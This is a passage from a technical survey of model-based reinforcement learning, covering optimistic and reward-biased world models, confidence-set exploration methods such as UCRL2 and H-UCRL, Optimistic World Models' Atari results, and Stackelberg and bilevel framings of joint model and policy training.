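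ALM's penalty may also make its model less optimistic than MnM's. Suppose the encoder represents option A's two outcomes as 1 and 3, each with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted reward equals the representation. The penalty compares the prediction with whichever outcome occurred, so the model can't gain by making the good one more likely. Its best prediction is $2 + \sigma^2$, slightly above the midpoint. With $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 2.01, whereas MnM's best model predicts 2.5. Rewards that rise more steeply with the representation would allow a larger upward shift.

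In another experiment, Ghugare and colleagues trained the encoder and model by maximum likelihood and left the policy's objective unchanged, and returns were lower. This could be more direct evidence for joint training, but the difference could also come from how the encoder was trained. They describe this version as learning its encoder by reconstructing observations, so the encoder had to keep details that the task may not need. ALM's representations also sped up learning in a version that trained its policy with TD3, a method that doesn't use a world model.

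I think ALM's easy-to-predict representations explain its results better than optimism in its model does. MnM's grid-world experiment is still the best evidence that optimism itself helps.

Ghugare and colleagues also measured the gap between ALM's objective and the returns the policy obtained on Ant and Walker2D. They report that the objective was a biased estimate, as expected from the theory, but that its bias varied less across states and actions than REDQ's did. This variation matters more than the average bias for choosing actions, because a constant bias doesn't change which action looks best.

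### Joint training since 2025

Many recent systems train a world model and a policy together without rewarding the model for high returns. Zhu describes world-action models, which learn to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the agent's own action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$ and the task $g$:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g).$$

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. Both learn from recorded behaviour, and Zhu's account includes no term for return or bound on it. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for exaggerating success, though it may still do so if most of its recordings show successful attempts. Zhu also cites Fast-WAM, which trains on both kinds of prediction but can choose actions without generating future frames. It performs competitively with systems that do generate them, which fits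 the evidence from ALM that much of the benefit comes from better representations.

*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics (2026)* keeps a consistency loss between predicted and actual representations but trains the value function and the policy with separate losses.

Joint objectives can also fail in ways unrelated to return. In Zhu's example, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next representation perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions. *ELA* (2026) addresses a related risk in robots that learn from video. It trains a policy together with a model that infers "latent actions", compact codes for what changed between frames, and encourages codes that the policy can easily predict. To avoid shortcuts, it alternates between two kinds of update and holds the policy fixed while it adjusts the codes. It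 also learns stable codes for the first 5,000 iterations before it trains the policy.

*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization (2026)* claims steady policy improvement "within the world model". This claim is about the predicted return $J_q(\pi)$, which can rise while the real return $J_p(\pi)$ falls. The method's KL penalty keeps the policy that results from search close to the policy before search. This should make exploitation harder, but the penalty does not apply to the model's predictions.

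*Optimistic World Models* (2026) is closer to MnM because it updates the dynamics model partly to increase the return of imagined episodes. Its stated purpose is exploration, so it uses the model's optimism to decide what the agent should try next.

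## Optimism used for exploration: reward-biased estimation and Optimistic World Models

An agent that is still collecting data can benefit from overestimating its options. If it overrates an untried action, it will try the action and discover its mistake, but if it underrates the action, it will avoid it and the mistake can last indefinitely. Control theorists recognised this problem around 1980 and addressed it by deliberately biasing the model towards high returns. *Optimistic World Models* applies the same method to agents that learn from images.

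### How an accurate model can lock in a poor policy

Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and each play pays 1 or nothing (a bandit problem). The left arm has paid 6 times in 10, which matches its true rate of 0.6. The right arm paid nothing on its only play, but its true rate is 0.8. Maximum likelihood estimates the two rates as 0.6 and 0, so an agent that acts on these estimates plays left forever. Its estimate for the left arm keeps improving, and the prediction gap is zero because its average return matches its predicted return. But it earns 0.2 less per play, on average, than it would from the right arm.

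Borkar and Varaiya described the general problem in 1979. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result. Suppose an agent repeatedly fits a model by maximum likelihood and follows the policy that is best in that model. In the limit, the model $q_\infty$ and the policy $\pi_\infty$ satisfy

$$q_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)).$$

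The model is then accurate for the actions the policy takes, but it can be wrong about all the others. Mandl showed in 1974 that the agent avoids this problem, known as closed-loop identification, if the predictions of any two candidate models differ for every action in every state. A bandit doesn't meet that condition, because two models can make the same prediction for the left arm and different predictions for the right.

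Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the remaining error has a direction. The policy $\pi_\infty$ is the best one in the model, and the model predicts its return correctly. So the highest return available in the model equals a return that the agent really gets, which can't exceed the best achievable one:

$$\max_\pi J_{q_\infty}(\pi) = J_p(\pi_\infty) \le \max_\pi J_p(\pi).$$

The surviving models therefore tend to make the world look worse than it is, which is the reverse of the optimizer's curse. In a one-off choice, overestimates cause the harm because the agent picks them. When the agent chooses repeatedly, it tests its overestimates but not its underestimates.

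### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to favour models in which the agent could do well. At time $t$, their agent picks the model

$$q_t \in \arg\max_q \left\{ \alpha(t)\,\max_\pi J_q(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log q(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \right\}$$

and follows the policy that is best in it. Here $J$ is the long-run average reward per step. The second term is the usual log-likelihood, averaged over the records, and $\alpha(t)$ sets the strength of the bias. It has to satisfy two conditions:

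$$\alpha(t) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\alpha(t) \to \infty.$$

If we multiply the objective by $t$, the reward has a weight of $a = t\,\alpha(t)$ against the total log-likelihood. This weight must grow without limit but more slowly than the number of records; for example, it could be $\log t$. Kumar and Becker's original version multiplied the likelihood by a power of the reward, while Hung, Hsieh and Liu (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, describe the method in the additive form used here.

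The proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy combines the two conditions:

1. Because $\alpha(t)$ goes to zero, the bias can't outweigh the evidence about actions that the agent keeps taking. Closed-loop identification still holds, so $J_{q_\infty}(\pi_\infty) = J_p(\pi_\infty)$.
2. Because $t\,\alpha(t)$ goes to infinity, the agent never settles on a model whose best return is lower than the true best, so $J_{q_\infty}(\pi_\infty) \ge \max_\pi J_p(\pi)$.
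3. Together these give $J_p(\pi_\infty) \ge \max_\pi J_p(\pi)$, which is possible only if $\pi_\infty$ is optimal.

The model may still be wrong about actions that the agent has given up, but those errors no longer cost anything.

#### The bandit at two weights

For the two arms, the agent maximises

$$a\,\max(\theta_L, \theta_R) + 6\log\theta_L + 4\log(1-\theta_L) + \log(1-\theta_R),$$

where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_R$ are the model's rates for the left and right arms. It can raise the first term by exaggerating either arm. The table compares the best model of each sort.

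| Weight $a$ | Best model that favours left | Score | Best model that favours right | Score | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | left 0.70, right 0 | −3.46 | left 0.60, right 0.80 | −4.34 | left |
| 15 | left 0.82, right 0 | 4.25 | left 0.60, right 0.93 | 4.56 | right |

Exaggerating the right arm's success rate worsens the fit to the data less, because that arm has only one recorded failure and the left arm has four. But the left arm starts ahead because it adds $0.6a$ to the score without any distortion, and at $a = 5$ this is enough to keep the agent on the left. The agent switches to the right arm near $a = 12.3$.

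Once the agent plays the right arm, the reward bias affects the model's estimate less as data accumulate. If the arm pays 80 times in 100 plays and the weight stays at 15, the model's estimated rate is 0.822. After 800 payments in 1,000 plays, it is 0.802.

The weight has to keep growing because, with a fixed weight, two unlucky plays can make the agent abandon the better arm permanently. Suppose the weight stays at 15 and the right arm fails again on its second try, which happens one time in five. The agent goes back to the left arm. Measured from the unbiased fit, the best model that favours the right arm now scores 8.97. As long as the left arm keeps paying 60% of the time, its score never falls below $15 \times 0.6 = 9$, so the agent never returns to the right arm. With a weight of 20, the two figures would be 13.4 and 12, and the agent would eventually try the right arm again.

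#### What the guarantee costs

An agent can converge in the long run and still lose a lot of reward on the way. Regret measures this loss as the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. Mete and colleagues prove that a version of the method has regret that grows only with the logarithm of time. In their simulations, it also did better than both UCRL2 (a leading optimistic algorithm) and a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random model that fits the data and acts on it.

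The theorem needs a very strong bias. Its weight is a constant times a logarithm, and the constant must exceed

$$\frac{|X|^3\,|U|}{2\,p_{\min}\,\Delta_{\min}},$$

where $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. With three states, two actions and 0.1 for both of the other quantities, the constant is above 2,700. After 1,000 steps, the reward would have a weight of more than 45,000 against 1,000 records. A designer also wouldn't normally know the gap between the two best policies before the agent has learned anything.

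### Choosing the best plausible model

UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, reaches the same goal by another route. It keeps a confidence set $\mathcal{M}_t$, which contains every model that the data haven't made implausible, and then picks the model and policy together:

$$\max_\pi \max_{q \in \mathcal{M}_t} J_q(\pi).$$

Reward-biased estimation penalizes departures from the data, whereas this method allows any departure up to a limit and forbids larger ones. In the bandit, the one-sided 95% upper limits are 0.85 for the left arm and 0.95 for the right, so the agent tries the right arm. The confidence level has the same role as the weight $a$. At 50%, the right arm's limit is only 0.5, and the agent stays on the left.

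Searching over every plausible model is usually impossible in large problems. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a way to turn the search into ordinary planning. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, fits a model with a mean prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and writes a plausible next state as

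$$\tilde s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a) + \omega, \qquad \eta \in [-1,1]^d.$$

Here $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval and $\omega$ is random noise. The planner treats $\eta$ as an extra set of controls. It plans as though it could choose any result within the model's uncertainty, but the agent acts with only the real controls. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler implementation, which draws several plausible next states at each imagined step and keeps the one with the highest reward.

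The planner cannot control $\omega$. Here $\sigma$ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and $\omega$ represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the environment itself. H-UCRL is optimistic only about epistemic uncertainty.

Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. An agent that averages over its uncertainty expects a sure penalty and an unlikely reward, so it does nothing. When the penalty was large enough, only H-UCRL reliably swung the pendulum up. Thompson sampling failed, apparently because the agent has to commit to one model for the whole episode. If an ensemble needs 5 models to cover the possibilities for one step, it needs $5^{10}$, almost 10 million, to cover ten steps. H-UCRL can instead combine the favourable parts of different models.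 On two robot-arm tasks with rewards at every step, all the methods did equally well, so optimism didn't help when the reward was easy to find.

### Why regret can't exceed the prediction gap

The case for this kind of optimism rests on a short argument. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real environment. Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi$ and that its model predicts at least as much as the best achievable return, $J_q(\pi) \ge J_p(\pi^*)$. Subtracting $J_p(\pi)$ from both sides gives

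$$\underbrace{J_p(\pi^*) - J_p(\pi)}_{\text{regret}} \;\le\; \underbrace{J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)}_{\text{prediction gap}}.$$

So if such an agent gets what it expected, it must be acting optimally. If it gets less, it has visited places where its model was wrong, and the new data will correct the model there. An agent whose optimism meets the condition can't end up like the agent that always played left, which had no prediction gap but a regret of 0.2 per play.

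Two values of $a$ show why the condition matters. At $a = 5$, the agent predicts a payoff of 0.70 from the left arm, which is optimistic but below the 0.8 it could get from the right arm. Its prediction gap is 0.10 and its regret is 0.20. At $a = 15$, it predicts 0.93 from the right arm, which is above 0.8. Its prediction gap is 0.13 and its regret is zero.

A confidence set meets the condition whenever it contains the true dynamics, because the agent could then have picked those dynamics along with $\pi^*$. Curi and colleagues then show that the gap is at most a constant times the model's uncertainty along the path the agent took. Each visit reduces that uncertainty. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. In the pendulum experiment, the agent imagined reaching the top in the first episode, and the gap between the real and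 imagined paths closed within a few more.

#### Putting the optimism in the reward

The extra controls in H-UCRL become a burden in large problems. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables would need 88. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, leave the model alone and pay the policy for visiting uncertain places. Their agent plans with the mean prediction and maximises

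$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\right].$$

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$ and a few assumptions about the dynamics, this total is very likely to be an upper bound on the true return of every policy at once. The regret argument then applies. The bonus encourages exploration, which MnM's penalty discourages. In practice they tune $\lambda$ automatically instead of using the value from the theorem.

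Their test on a radio-controlled car shows the lock-in problem on real hardware. The car had to drift into a parking space and got a reward only when it came close to succeeding. Without the bonus, the method worked in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. In simulation, with a reward that gave more guidance, the two versions did about equally well.

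#### One objective for model and policy

*Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) returns to the reward-biased approach with an algorithm called MEX, which chooses the model and the policy together to maximise the predicted return minus a fixed multiple of the model's total loss. MnM also has a joint objective, but it penalises the model differently. MEX's loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded data, which corresponds to $D(p \,\|\, q)$, so the model cannot assign zero probability to anything that has been recorded. This loss also grows with each new record, while the reward term stays the same size.

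For a run of $K$ episodes, their theorem makes the multiple proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The weight of the reward relative to the data is then proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, so it grows with the length of the run but more slowly than the data, much as Kumar and Becker required. Total regret also grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

### Optimistic World Models

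Kumar, of Kumar and Becker, is also an author of *Optimistic World Models*, which appeared in February 2026. *Optimistic World Models* adds reward bias to two existing agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both learn a world model from experience and train their policy in episodes that the model generates. The only change is an extra term in the model's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log q(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \;-\; c \sum_{\ell} H_\ell.$$

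The sums run over the steps of an imagined episode. The advantage $A_\ell$ measures how much better the episode went from step $\ell$ onward than the agent's value estimate predicted. Training makes the imagined transition more likely if the episode went better than predicted and less likely if it went worse, as policy-gradient methods do with actions. The last term rewards the entropy $H_\ell$ of the model's predictions, which keeps the model from putting all its probability on a lucky outcome. Removing this term hurt performance in the paper's tests.

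The theory requires $\alpha$ to shrink as data accumulate, but the main experiments hold it at 0.0001. A constant value satisfies $t\,\alpha(t) \to \infty$ but violates $\alpha(t) \to 0$. The paper calls a constant "perhaps too simplistic" and suggests adapting $\alpha$ during training. It tests several values on a task where the agent must swing a pole upright on a moving cart and is rewarded only near the goal. Small values helped, but performance was poor at $\alpha = 0.1$.

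#### Where the 55 points come from

The main result is on Atari100K, a set of 26 video games that the agent can play for only about two hours each. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% over ten runs per game, compared with 97.45% for the original.

Two games account for nearly all of this difference of 55.2 points.

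| Game | DreamerV3, mean | Optimistic version, mean | DreamerV3, interquartile mean | Optimistic version, interquartile mean | Contribution to the 55.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 16,816 | 8,737 | 7,213 | 30.6 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | 91,717 | 14,107 | 69,470 | 23.0 |
| Other 24 games | 70.2% | 72.0% | | | 1.6 |

The gain on Up N Down was spread across runs, since the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores, rose almost fivefold. On Krull, the interquartile mean fell. If it covers the middle six of the ten runs, the best two must have averaged more than 55,000, so the gain in Krull's mean score came from a couple of exceptional runs. Both games weigh heavily in the average across games because the agents play them far better than the human reference. The optimistic version had the higher mean on 14 games, the lower on 11, and tied on one.

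Optimism should help most when rewards are rare, and some evidence supports this. On Acrobot Swingup Sparse, a control task where the original agent almost never found the reward, the mean return rose from 8 to 35 with direct measurements of the state and from 14 to 39 with images. On the game Private Eye, the mean rose from 894 to 1,676, though the median was 100 for both versions and a human scores about 69,600. The optimistic version of STORM averaged 6.4 on Freeway, where the original scored nothing, but its median was also zero, so at most two of its five runs scored anything. Returns on many of the other control tasks changed little.

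These results suggest that a slight optimistic bias does no harm in most games and sometimes helps a lot. The paper reports the agents' real scores but not the gap between imagined and real returns, so the results don't show how optimistic the models became.

### What is left when the agent knows the odds

H-UCRL and VMBPO both train an agent to expect better results than it will get. H-UCRL's optimism is exploratory and concerns which model is true. An agent that doesn't know how often the right arm gives a reward assumes a favourable rate until the data rule it out. The models in VMBPO and MnM instead exaggerate the chance of a lucky outcome, even when the true odds are already known.

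This suggests testing whether the model still overestimates returns when the agent has unlimited data on every action or is given the true dynamics. The gamble that returns 1 or 3 with equal probability has a true mean of 2, so a prediction that stayed above 2 would be an overestimate.

| Method | Source of the optimism | Prediction for the gamble with the true odds known |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-biased estimation with $\alpha(t) \to 0$ | Little data | 2 |
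| UCRL2 and H-UCRL | Little data | 2 |
| SOMBRL | Little data, through a bonus in the reward | 2, with no bonus left |
| Reward-biased estimation with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 | Little data and chance outcomes | 2.62 |
| VMBPO with $\eta = 1$ | Chance outcomes | 2.76 |
| MnM | Chance outcomes | 2.5, offset by a penalty when the agent chooses |

An exploratory agent might try the gamble several times but would eventually choose the certain 2.3, whereas VMBPO at $\eta = 1$ would keep preferring the gamble.

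The fourth row shows that reward bias passes the test only if it fades. Suppose all the records concern the gamble and $\alpha$ stays constant. However many records there are, the best model maximises

$$\alpha\,(1 + 2q_3) + \tfrac12\log q_3 + \tfrac12\log(1-q_3),$$

where $q_3$ is the probability of a 3. At $\alpha = 1$ this gives $q_3 = 0.81$. For small $\alpha$, the model overestimates the return by about $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which is the same as VMBPO's error with $\eta = \alpha$. A reward bias that never fades therefore turns into the self-serving kind.

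*Optimistic World Models* keeps $\alpha$ constant, so it strictly fails the test. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the error in the gamble would be only 0.0001. This estimate is rough at best, because the algorithm rescales its advantages and adds the entropy term. The bias also has more effect on transitions that are common in imagined episodes but rare in the records. Most of the Atari and control tasks have too little randomness to reveal much harm from the bias, as do the tasks used to test VMBPO.

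One can approximate the test on a trained agent by choosing an action it has tried thousands of times in similar states and comparing the predicted frequency of good outcomes with the recorded frequency. Exploratory optimism should have nearly disappeared for such an action. If the model still predicts too many good outcomes, more experience probably won't fix it, though a network with too little capacity could also fail the test this way.

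The distinction also depends on the agent telling ignorance from chance. Curi and colleagues note that ensembles of deterministic networks don't represent chance correctly. If an agent using such an ensemble mistakes the randomness of a gamble for something it has yet to learn, its optimistic planner will keep betting on the good outcome, and H-UCRL will behave like VMBPO.

### When exploratory optimism fails

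The regret argument bounds the agent's loss by the prediction gap and relies on new data to close that gap. Without new data, the gap stays open. Suppose the right arm's average reward is only 0.1. At $a = 15$, an agent that keeps learning returns to the left arm after one more failure. An agent trained on the 11 records and then frozen plays right forever and loses 0.5 per play on average. Optimism is therefore a poor rule for learning from a fixed dataset, where it favours the options with the least evidence.

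Optimism is also dangerous when a mistake can't be undone. Curi and colleagues assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. Mete and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. Both assumptions rule out an action that permanently breaks a robot. An optimistic agent may take such an action because it has never tried it, and its model is corrected too late. Even when resets are possible, a regret bound doesn't prevent crashes. Each crash adds only one bad episode to the total regret, which can grow slowly and still include several crashes.

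Another mistake is to read the optimistic return as a forecast. At $a = 15$ the agent's model estimates the right arm's success rate at 0.93, although the only data are a single failure. That estimate is useful for deciding what to try, and a confidence-set method gives a similar figure that is at least a valid upper limit. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, as would the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0. An honest forecast would allow for almost any rate up to about 0.95. SOMBRL makes it easier to separate exploration from forecasting, because its model is not biased towards high returns and one can leave out the bonus when predicting the task reward.

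Finally, optimism may not help an agent that is too confident in its model. Curi and colleagues assume calibration, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty estimates, and they note that neural networks are not generally calibrated without correction. MEX assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If either assumption is false, the highest return the agent considers possible may be lower than the highest it could actually get. It can then settle for the left arm again, with a prediction gap of zero.

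## Model and policy as players in a Stackelberg game

MnM, VMBPO and reward-biased estimation all put the return into the model's training objective. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) leaves it out and treats the policy and the model as two players with different objectives. The policy player maximizes return inside the model, and the model player minimizes its error in predicting what really happens when that policy acts. How well each player does depends on what the other does, so the result can depend on which one moves first.

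### What a leader gains by going first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) observes it and plays its best response. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote about market structure in 1934.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If they choose their quantities at the same time, the only stable outcome is that each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead commits first to making $x_1$ units, the follower's best response is $(12 - x_1)/2$. The leader does best with 6 units, and the follower responds with 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

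A leader that learns by small steps will find this outcome only if its gradient includes the follower's response. If $f_1$ is the leader's profit and $x_2^*$ the follower's best response, then

$$\frac{d f_1}{d x_1} = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{d x_2^*}{d x_1}.$$

At 4 units each, the first term is zero, so a firm that treats its rival's output as fixed has no reason to change its own. But the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes, and each unit cut is worth 4 to the leader. The second term is therefore 2, so the leader should make more.

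When there is no formula for the follower's response, the implicit function theorem still gives its slope at the best response:

$$\frac{d x_2^*}{d x_1} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 f_2}{\partial x_2^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 f_2}{\partial x_2\,\partial x_1}.$$

For the two firms this is $-1/2$. For a neural network, the second derivative in brackets becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. As *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) explains, inverting such a matrix takes too much computation and memory when there are many variables. Most practical algorithms approximate or drop the second term.

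### The game between policy and model

Rajeswaran and colleagues give the two players these objectives:

$$\text{policy: } \max_\pi J_q(\pi), \qquad \text{model: } \min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. The model's objective amounts to maximum likelihood on the data the policy collects.

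The return doesn't appear in the model's loss. If the policy keeps choosing option A, the best model gives a 3 its true probability of 1/2, not MnM's 3/4, however large the better outcome is. The policy can still exploit the model's accidental errors, but when it acts on them in the real environment, those errors raise the model's loss on the resulting data.

#### How good is an equilibrium?

At an approximate equilibrium, neither player can improve much by changing its own choice. Rajeswaran and colleagues require that the model's expected KL error be at most $\epsilon$ at every time step, and that no policy earn more than $\delta$ above the current one in the model. They also assume that the agent knows the reward function and the distribution of starting states. Their proof splits the loss compared with the best real policy $\pi^*$ into three parts:

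$$J_p(\pi^*) - J_p(\pi) = \underbrace{J_p(\pi^*) - J_q(\pi^*)}_{\text{best policy underrated}} + \underbrace{J_q(\pi^*) - J_q(\pi)}_{\text{at most } \delta} + \underbrace{J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)}_{\text{prediction gap}}.$$

The prediction gap is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is as loose as the earlier ones, but better data and more training do shrink it.

They don't necessarily shrink the first part, which depends on how the model behaves along the path of a policy the agent may never have tried. For example, the agent that always played the left slot-machine arm had a model with no error on the data it received, and no policy did better inside that model. This was an exact equilibrium, yet the agent lost 0.2 per play. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the exploration problem and suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states.

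#### Who should lead?

In theory, letting the policy lead solves the problem. If the policy commits to the right arm, the model will learn that the arm's average reward is 0.8, and a leader that anticipates this will choose that arm. More generally, if the model is always accurate for the current policy, its predicted return equals the real one, and the leader faces the original problem of finding the best policy in the real environment. But to anticipate what the model would learn from the right arm, the agent needs to know how often that arm gives a reward, and it can find this out only by playing the arm.

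A leading model's objective creates no such preference. The model can predict 0 for the right arm and get data only from left plays, or predict 0.8 and get data only from right plays, and its error is zero either way.

The model can even lower its loss by making a false prediction that changes the policy's choice. Suppose option B always returns 1.9 instead of 2.3, so A, with its mean of 2, is the better choice. The model predicts a single number for each option, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for A has an average squared error of 1, while B can be predicted exactly. If the model predicts 1.5 for A, the policy switches to B and the error drops to zero, because the agent no longer collects data on A. This incentive favours options that are easy to predict over options with higher returns. It exists only if the model's gradient includes the policy's response, and the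 practical algorithms leave that term out.

### Two algorithms and their speeds

Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the response term whether the model or the policy leads, so the leader's update doesn't account for how the follower will react. The order of play still determines how fast each player learns. In each round, the follower comes close to its best response while the leader changes only a little.

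With the policy as leader (PAL), the agent collects data with its current policy, fits the model closely to recent data, and then improves the policy cautiously. With the model as leader (MAL), the agent optimises the policy thoroughly in the current model, collects data with that policy, and updates the model on all the data collected so far. Because new data are only a small part of the total, the model changes slowly. The table gives the main settings for both.

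| Setting | Policy as leader | Model as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates per round | 4 | 25 |
| Model's passes over its data per round | 100 | 10 |
| Real steps the model trains on | latest 2,500 | all |
| New real steps per round | up to 1,000 | up to 3,000 |
| Real steps before the first round | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The two speeds expose the agent to exploitation in different ways. PAL gives the policy little time to search the model before new data arrive. MAL lets the policy search much longer, then collects data wherever that search led. A fast follower does not guarantee success, though. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) proves that a leader using reinforcement learning can diverge when its followers switch to their best response immediately.

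#### Results

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four algorithms on simulated robot tasks, such as turning a faucet with a three-fingered claw and rotating a pen in a hand, with five random seeds each. PAL and MAL learned all the tasks efficiently, and PAL was faster. When the model and policy took small steps at the same time, the agent eventually reached nearly 100% success but needed considerably more data. When each was fully optimised against the other's previous version, the agent made no consistent progress. All four algorithms used the same policy update and an ensemble of models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order and speed of learning fairly well.

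They also compared PAL and MAL with published results on standard benchmark tasks. Their method needed about half as much data as MBPO on a pendulum and on the one-legged Hopper, and about a tenth as much as the other baselines. These algorithms differ in many ways besides the order of play.

Two further tests changed a robot-arm task during training. When the forearm's length changed after 10,000 steps, PAL recovered faster because its model soon discarded the old data. When the goals moved after 8,000 steps, MAL recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area.

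For the faucet task, Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions drifted from reality. Long-range errors in the faucet's angle were about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. The errors were smaller when the policy reacted to the model's predictions than when the model replayed a recorded series of actions. They conclude that the policy steers towards states where the model is accurate. A simpler explanation is that a good policy turns the faucet to the same target in the model and in reality, so the predicted and real angles converge. Under either explanation, a policy that turned the faucet only in the model's predictions would have produced a large error, so the result is some evidence against exploitation.

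#### Recent systems that alternate

Much larger systems have since adopted the practice of refitting the model to the current policy's real data. *VLAW* (2026) names over-optimism as a major problem for video models of robots, because most of their training data show successful demonstrations. It runs the policy on a real robot and fine-tunes the model on data that include the resulting successes and failures. *CoMAP* (2026) trains a language-model agent together with a world model that predicts text, and starts the world model's training on real transitions from the agent's own behaviour.

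*CoNav-UAV* (2026) applies the alternating scheme to cooperating drones. The leader is a vision-language model with frozen weights, whose behavior changes only through written guidelines. The follower is a large model that turns images and instructions into actions. The system cannot differentiate the follower's best response or look it up, so it refits the follower to the current leader's instructions.

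### Choosing a model by the policy it produces

Accuracy on visited states is still a stand-in for what the designer wants. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, train the model directly for the real performance of the policy it leads to. Their method, optimal model design (OMD), is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another:

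$$\max_\theta\; J_p(\pi_\theta) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\theta \text{ is the best policy in the model } q_\theta.$$

If the subscript on $J$ were $q_\theta$ instead of $p$, the model could raise its score by predicting that A always returns 3. With $p$, that prediction makes the policy choose A, which lowers the real return from 2.3 to 2 and lowers the model's score with it.

The gradient follows the chain from the model's parameters $\theta$ to the value function $Q^*$ that planning in the model produces, then to the policy, and finally to the real return:

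$$\frac{d J_p}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J_p}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Q^*}\cdot\frac{d Q^*}{d\theta}.$$

The first factor comes from real experience. The second is simple because the policy is a smooth function of the values that gives most of the probability to the highest-valued actions. The third, the follower's response, comes from the implicit function theorem.

This objective leads to the right choice, but the model's forecast can still be wrong. In the original gamble, every model that ranks B first earns 2.3, including one that predicts B will pay 50. For larger problems, Nikishin and colleagues use a different objective, which they chose because it needed fewer samples. It trains the value function inside the model, then checks those values against rewards and next states recorded in the real environment, which would also catch a false value of 50 for B.

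They also replace the inverted matrix with the identity matrix and take a single step of value learning for each model update. Surprisingly, using the exact inverse didn't help. They suggest it may be useful only near the follower's best response, which a single step of value learning doesn't reach.

#### Useful models that predict badly

Nikishin and colleagues tested OMD on cartpole with models too small to be accurate. Even with one unit in each hidden layer, OMD could reach the maximum return of 500. In that run, the model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. OMD's models had larger prediction errors than randomly initialised ones, yet led to higher returns than models trained for accuracy. OMD also performed better when irrelevant random numbers were added to the state, and results on HalfCheetah were similar. OMD has the greatest advantage when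 an accurate model is hard to learn, as in these tests, since an accurate model would give a good policy anyway.

Even with real data, OMD tended to overestimate values, and the agent needed double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates, to perform well. Nikishin and colleagues conjecture that training a model to maximise returns can amplify the bias from taking the highest of several noisy estimates.

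#### Bilevel training for video models

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo et al., 2026) applies the same idea to video world models with more than a billion parameters. The policy takes one learning step on videos generated by the world model, and this step reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. The updated policy then runs for 30 episodes in a conventional simulator, which stands in for reality. The world model is updated so that the policy's learning step would produce a higher return in the simulator, which means the world model is not evaluated on its own predictions.

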